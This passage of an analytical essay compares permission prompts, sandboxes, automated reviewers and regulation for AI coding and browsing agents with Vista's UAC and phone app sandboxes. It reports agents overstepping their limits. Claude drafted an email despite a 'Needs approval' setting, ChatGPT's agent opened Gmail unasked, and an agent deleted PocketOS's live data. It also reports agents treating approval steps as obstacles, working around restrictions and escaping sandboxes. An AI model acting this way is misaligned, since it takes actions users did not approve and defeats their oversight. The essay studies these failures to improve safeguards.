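Vista's elevation prompts worked because customers complained to developers, who could fix a program once for everybody. Microsoft's *Windows platform security for AI agents* (2026) points out that agents often write complex new code for each prompt, so developers have no finished program to fix. If an agent writes a script that reads a whole photo folder when it needs only one picture, correcting that script won't change the next one it writes.

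Complaints about an agent's prompts go to the company that makes the harness. Developers of Vista programs couldn't switch off Windows' prompts, so they could only avoid them by making their programs need less access. A harness maker controls both the agent's access and the prompts, and it is quicker to prompt less often than to reduce access. Bypass modes and automated reviewers cut the number of prompts without taking away any of the agent's rights. Microsoft had the same control over its own Windows components, and in Windows 7 it let some of them gain administrator rights without a prompt.

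Training can help keep an agent within its permissions. According to Trębacz and colleagues, OpenAI trains the model in Codex to follow the permission policy even when nothing on the computer enforces it. But they also explain that OpenAI optimises the main agent to complete the user's task, which can lead it to treat an approval step as an obstacle, so OpenAI gave the approval decision to a separate agent. Anthropic similarly warns that written instructions influence what Claude tries to do but don't change what the harness allows.

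The makers of tools and connectors have the most in common with Vista's developers, because they maintain code that many agents call. A connector links an agent to an outside service such as email. According to Anthropic's documentation, the developer of an MCP server can mark a tool as requiring the user's interaction, and Claude Code's harness then shows a prompt even in bypass mode. The maker of a database connector could mark its delete command once for all customers. This works only if the maker marks the command, and an agent that also has the database password might delete the data with a shell command instead.

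Agents also need access to data that older protections left open or kept separate. UAC protected the system but not the user's documents. Phones went further and isolated apps from each other, which rarely inconveniences users because a photo editor has no use for a banking app's files. But an agent that checks a bank statement against receipts in the user's email needs access to both at once. Google's reviewers had the same difficulty with Tasker, whose core purpose was to automate almost anything. For a general-purpose agent, least privilege has to apply to each task, so the agent would get access to the statement and receipts for ten minutes and then lose it.

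### Defaults and ordinary actions

People mostly keep a default until it blocks their work, and this seems as true of agents as of operating systems. The easiest lesson to transfer is therefore to set a default that permits routine work. Codex already has one, since about 93% of the actions in OpenAI's snapshot stayed inside the sandbox and needed no approval. In Claude Code's auto mode, edits in the working folder need no approval from the user or the reviewer. The exceptions include shell startup files. An agent that could change those files could plant a command to run later without any checks, much as some Flatpak apps could escape their sandbox. Both defaults still expose the project's own files, where most of the damage in Zhong and colleagues' reports occurred.

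The Mac's file chooser grants access through something the user does anyway, and each click identifies exactly one file or folder. The nearest equivalent for an agent is the choice of a project folder when a session starts. Some companies also treat the user's instructions as permission. Codex's reviewer, for example, can approve a risky action if the user explicitly asked for it. But an instruction is less precise than a click, so the reviewer has to interpret the request. "Clean up my photos" could mean deleting exact duplicates or every blurred picture.

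In *How Agents Ask for Permission*, Michael and Roesner (2026) tried five commercial agents in May and June and found problems with both approaches. They set the Claude chatbot's permission to "Needs approval" and asked for an email draft, which it created without a prompt. In the browser's log, the request to create the draft was labeled as needing no approval, and Claude's explanation was that the researchers' request had implied permission. A draft does little harm, but users could turn off this kind of inference only by blocking the tool entirely. In Claude Cowork, users could grant access to a folder but could not revoke it within the app. New sessions started without the access, but old sessions still had it when reopened.

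### Credentials, compatibility and deadlines

A temporary credential, like the single-use token in Windows' Administrator protection, might have prevented the deletion of PocketOS's live data. The agent was working on a test system, and a token that covered only that system and expired with the job could not have deleted anything live. A harness maker can't create such tokens alone, because the service that holds the data has to issue them and the user or the harness has to request a narrow one. MiniScope, a research system in Michael and Roesner's review, determines what to request by calculating the smallest set of privileges that a task needs.

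The closest example in a product comes from Docker's sandboxes. According to Docker, people who sign in to Gemini with a Google account inside a sandbox lose that sign-in when they remove the sandbox. This protection is modest because the sandbox could outlast many tasks, and removing the sign-in doesn't limit what any other password the user brings in can access.

Agents may need less compatibility work than old Windows programs did. A Windows program that ran into a new restriction failed until its developer or a shim fixed it. An agent can try another method, and in OpenAI's internal use, Codex found an acceptable one after more than half of its reviewer's denials. But an agent may also look for a way around a restriction that the user wanted to keep. The package managers and test programs that agents run are ordinary software that can't adapt this way, so they still fail in sandboxes.

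Anthropic had nearly five months to find out which harmless commands auto mode's reviewer blocked before making the mode the default on three plans. It released auto mode in March 2026 as a research preview on one plan, opened it to all Claude Code users on 10 July, and changed the default on 14 August. Apple, by contrast, announced the Mac sandbox before apps had a way to remember which files a user had chosen.

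Google's deadlines for Android apps worked because developers had code to rewrite and Google could refuse their updates. Among agent products, Anthropic's August date is the closest to a deadline, but it required no work from anyone. Anthropic promised to email Enterprise customers' administrators before changing those customers' default. A rule closer to Google's would set a date by which connector developers had to offer narrow, short-lived access or lose their listing.

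### What researchers propose and what companies sell

Many of the missing pieces exist as research prototypes. Michael and Roesner reviewed 21 proposals for letting users set an agent's permissions. Each pursued at least one of three aims, but none achieved all three. Twelve tried to save users effort, for example by letting them write rules in plain language. Eleven expressed the rules in a formal language precise enough for a computer to check. Twelve enforced the rules deterministically, so no AI model decides whether an action breaks them.

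Commercial agents mostly made users choose between frequent prompts and an automated reviewer they could barely see or control. ChatGPT's agent mode, which operates a browser on a remote computer, offered neither, and the researchers found no permission settings for that browser. It opened Gmail without asking, although ChatGPT's ordinary chat mode required permission to do so. Whether ChatGPT needed permission to access the same private email therefore depended on which mode the user had opened.

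Most of the commercial agents let users change or revoke a permission later, apart from problems like Cowork's, but only six of the 21 proposals clearly did. A proposal that predicts permissions from a user's past answers especially needs this feature, because the user may have been tired when answering.

Michael and Roesner compared designs and did not measure harm, so their review can't show that any of the proposals would protect people better. In Yan's experiment, participants who wrote their own rules blocked less overreach than those who approved each action, which is a reason for caution. But a company could enforce rules deterministically and ship its own rules instead of asking users to write them.

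### Who could refuse an agent

On phones, apps lost the most access when Google and Apple could refuse them. No single company has that power over agents, although several have part of it.

Microsoft can enforce limits on an agent from outside the harness. It offers developers several levels of isolation through MXC, its execution container, and has planned a small virtual machine for riskier work because models are getting better at escaping sandboxes. So far, harness makers decide whether to use MXC. Microsoft could refuse to run an agent that declares no limits, but Windows would first have to distinguish agents from other programs that run commands and edit files, such as terminals and build tools. Microsoft also sells a competing agent, so a strict rule could draw a complaint like the one Apple faced in France over its tracking prompt.

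Employers are in the best position today to enforce limits on agent tools. They can use Intune, Microsoft's system for managing company computers, to require MXC isolation with specific file rules. Anthropic lets organisations enforce Claude Code's sandbox for every developer. Organisations can also set a connector's tools to "ask", which makes the prompt appear even in bypass mode, in sessions that receive this setting. At least on a managed computer, an employee cannot avoid these limits as a Mac developer could by moving to another store. None of this helps people who work for themselves, or a small company with nobody to write the rules.

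The owner of a connector directory could refuse connectors that require broad access or don't mark destructive tools. This would work best for consumer agents that have no shell and can reach the user's accounts only through listed connectors, just as early iPhone users could install apps only through Apple's store. It would work less well for coding agents, because the user can install an MCP server from anywhere and the agent can write its own code to contact a service.

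### The Cyber Resilience Act

Regulators can impose a rule on all these companies at once. The European Union's *Cyber Resilience Act* (2024) requires manufacturers to supply hardware and software "with a secure by default configuration". The only exception is for tailor-made products, when the maker and a business customer agree otherwise. The requirement applies from 11 December 2027, but manufacturers have had to report actively exploited vulnerabilities and severe security incidents since 11 September 2026.

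Whether the law covers an agent depends mainly on how the user gets it. Orrick's *EU Cyber Resilience Act* (2026), a law firm's account of guidance the European Commission adopted in July, says the law covers software people install or otherwise run on their own systems, but usually not software that runs remotely. The guidance isn't binding, and the answers below are inferences from these general rules.

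| Software | Probably covered? | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Code or Codex on a user's computer | Yes | The user installs it, and it connects to a network |
| The same company's model, which the harness calls over the internet | Yes, as part of the product | The agent can't work without it |
| Another company's model, called by Cursor | Probably not as part of Cursor | Cursor's maker did not develop it or have it developed |
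| ChatGPT's agent mode, used through a website | Usually not | It runs remotely |
| A hobbyist's free, open-source harness | No, if the hobbyist makes no money from it | The law covers commercial supply |

Publishing the code for free would not necessarily exempt a large company. The law also treats supplying free software as commercial when the maker uses it to earn money from other services, which seems to describe a coding agent that brings in paying subscribers for a model.

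It is much less clear what a secure default for an agent would be. The duty depends on each manufacturer's assessment of the risks. Anthropic could argue that its reviewer makes auto mode secure enough, and a regulator could reply that the sandbox should be on by default. Technical standards may narrow the disagreement, and the European Commission's *Cyber Resilience Act* timetable lists some for 30 October 2027, only six weeks before the duty applies. Even a strict requirement would cover only the settings a product ships with, so users could presumably still turn on bypass mode.

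Products on the market by December 2027 are exempt from this duty unless their makers substantially modify them afterwards. According to Orrick, an update can count as a substantial modification if it changes the product's purpose or significantly alters its security risks. A bug fix would not normally qualify, but an update that let a coding agent operate every program on the desktop might. Because agent makers often add such abilities, few are likely to rely on the exemption for long.

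### When a stricter product loses users

Developers who disliked the Mac App Store's sandbox could sell their programs elsewhere, and Windows 8's sandboxed apps competed with unrestricted ones on the same computer. Agent makers also have to compete with less restricted products, and their users can switch easily. The 18 people whom Salerno and colleagues interviewed named 31 agents between them, so many already had a second one. There are no published figures on how many people have changed agents because of permissions. The nearest evidence is that frustrated Codex users switched to Full Access, which loses OpenAI no customers.

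Suppose 1,000 people use an agent with no limits, and a stricter version would prevent 90% of the harm to those who keep it. If 200 of them leave for an unrestricted rival and everyone does the same work as before, total harm still falls by 72%, but the company loses a fifth of its customers to the rival. A company acting alone therefore has a reason to avoid the stricter design, even though it is better for the users as a group.

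A legal requirement shared by all manufacturers would weaken that reason. Under the Commission's guidance, as Orrick describes it, manufacturers can't use their commercial strategy or costs to decide how much risk is acceptable. An agent maker therefore couldn't justify a permissive default by pointing to a competitor's more permissive one, but it could still offer a bypass to attract the same customers.

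However, stricter products aren't necessarily less attractive. Wu and colleagues asked developers what would make them willing to give agents more autonomy, and in more than half of the responses, developers asked for agents with limits, visible actions or changes that users could undo. People don't always choose what they ask for in a survey, but they would notice the benefit of a sandbox that removes hundreds of prompts. Companies can also make the safer option cheaper. When Anthropic announced its new default, it stopped charging Pro, Max and Team users for its reviewer's extra work.

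The companies' own staff use the reviewers widely. By April, more than half of the Codex desktop app's usage within OpenAI, measured by text processed, was in Auto-review mode. Anthropic staff told Willison in July that "almost every single person" there used auto mode. Outsiders may be less willing to use the reviewers than employees of the companies that make them, but this adoption suggests that experienced people can tolerate them.

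### Experts in disposable environments

Some users arguably need none of these limits. Docker's *YOLO Mode* argues that people can safely approve everything in an isolated, disposable environment with narrow access and no real secrets. An expert who gives an agent a copy of a project in such an environment can delete the environment if the agent ruins the copy. Asking that person to approve each command wastes time and protects nothing of value. Docker has a commercial interest in this argument because it makes such sandboxes, but Anthropic gives its users much the same advice.

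The argument depends more on the environment than on the expertise. OpenAI's staff knew a lot about agents, and some still let every Python command run outside the sandbox. Disposable environments also tend to acquire things that aren't disposable. An agent that publishes its code needs a GitHub login, and one that repairs a cloud server needs cloud credentials. The user may also copy the finished code, including anything harmful the agent added, out of the container and run it on an ordinary computer.

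A bypass that worked only in an isolated environment would suit these experts and still protect people who would otherwise turn off the checks on their own laptops. Docker's sandbox comes close. It starts Gemini without approval prompts and turns off Gemini's own sandbox, because the container already provides isolation. It also keeps the user's personal Gemini settings out of the container. This makes it convenient to skip the prompts safely, but people can still skip them outside the container.

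Claude Code partly restricts the mode that bypasses its checks. Users have to enable the mode when they start a session, and a project's shared settings file can't turn it on, so opening a stranger's code doesn't remove the checks. But Claude Code requires a recognised sandbox only for users with root rights, so anyone else can use the mode on an unprotected laptop.

Anthropic could extend that check to everybody. The harness would then have to detect many kinds of container and virtual machine, and it would sometimes refuse to start in a safe one that it failed to detect. Companies with unusual systems would need a way to register them. Users of an open-source harness could delete the check. Even a perfect check would establish only that the agent was in a container, and PocketOS could still have lost its database if its agent had run in a container that held the same token.
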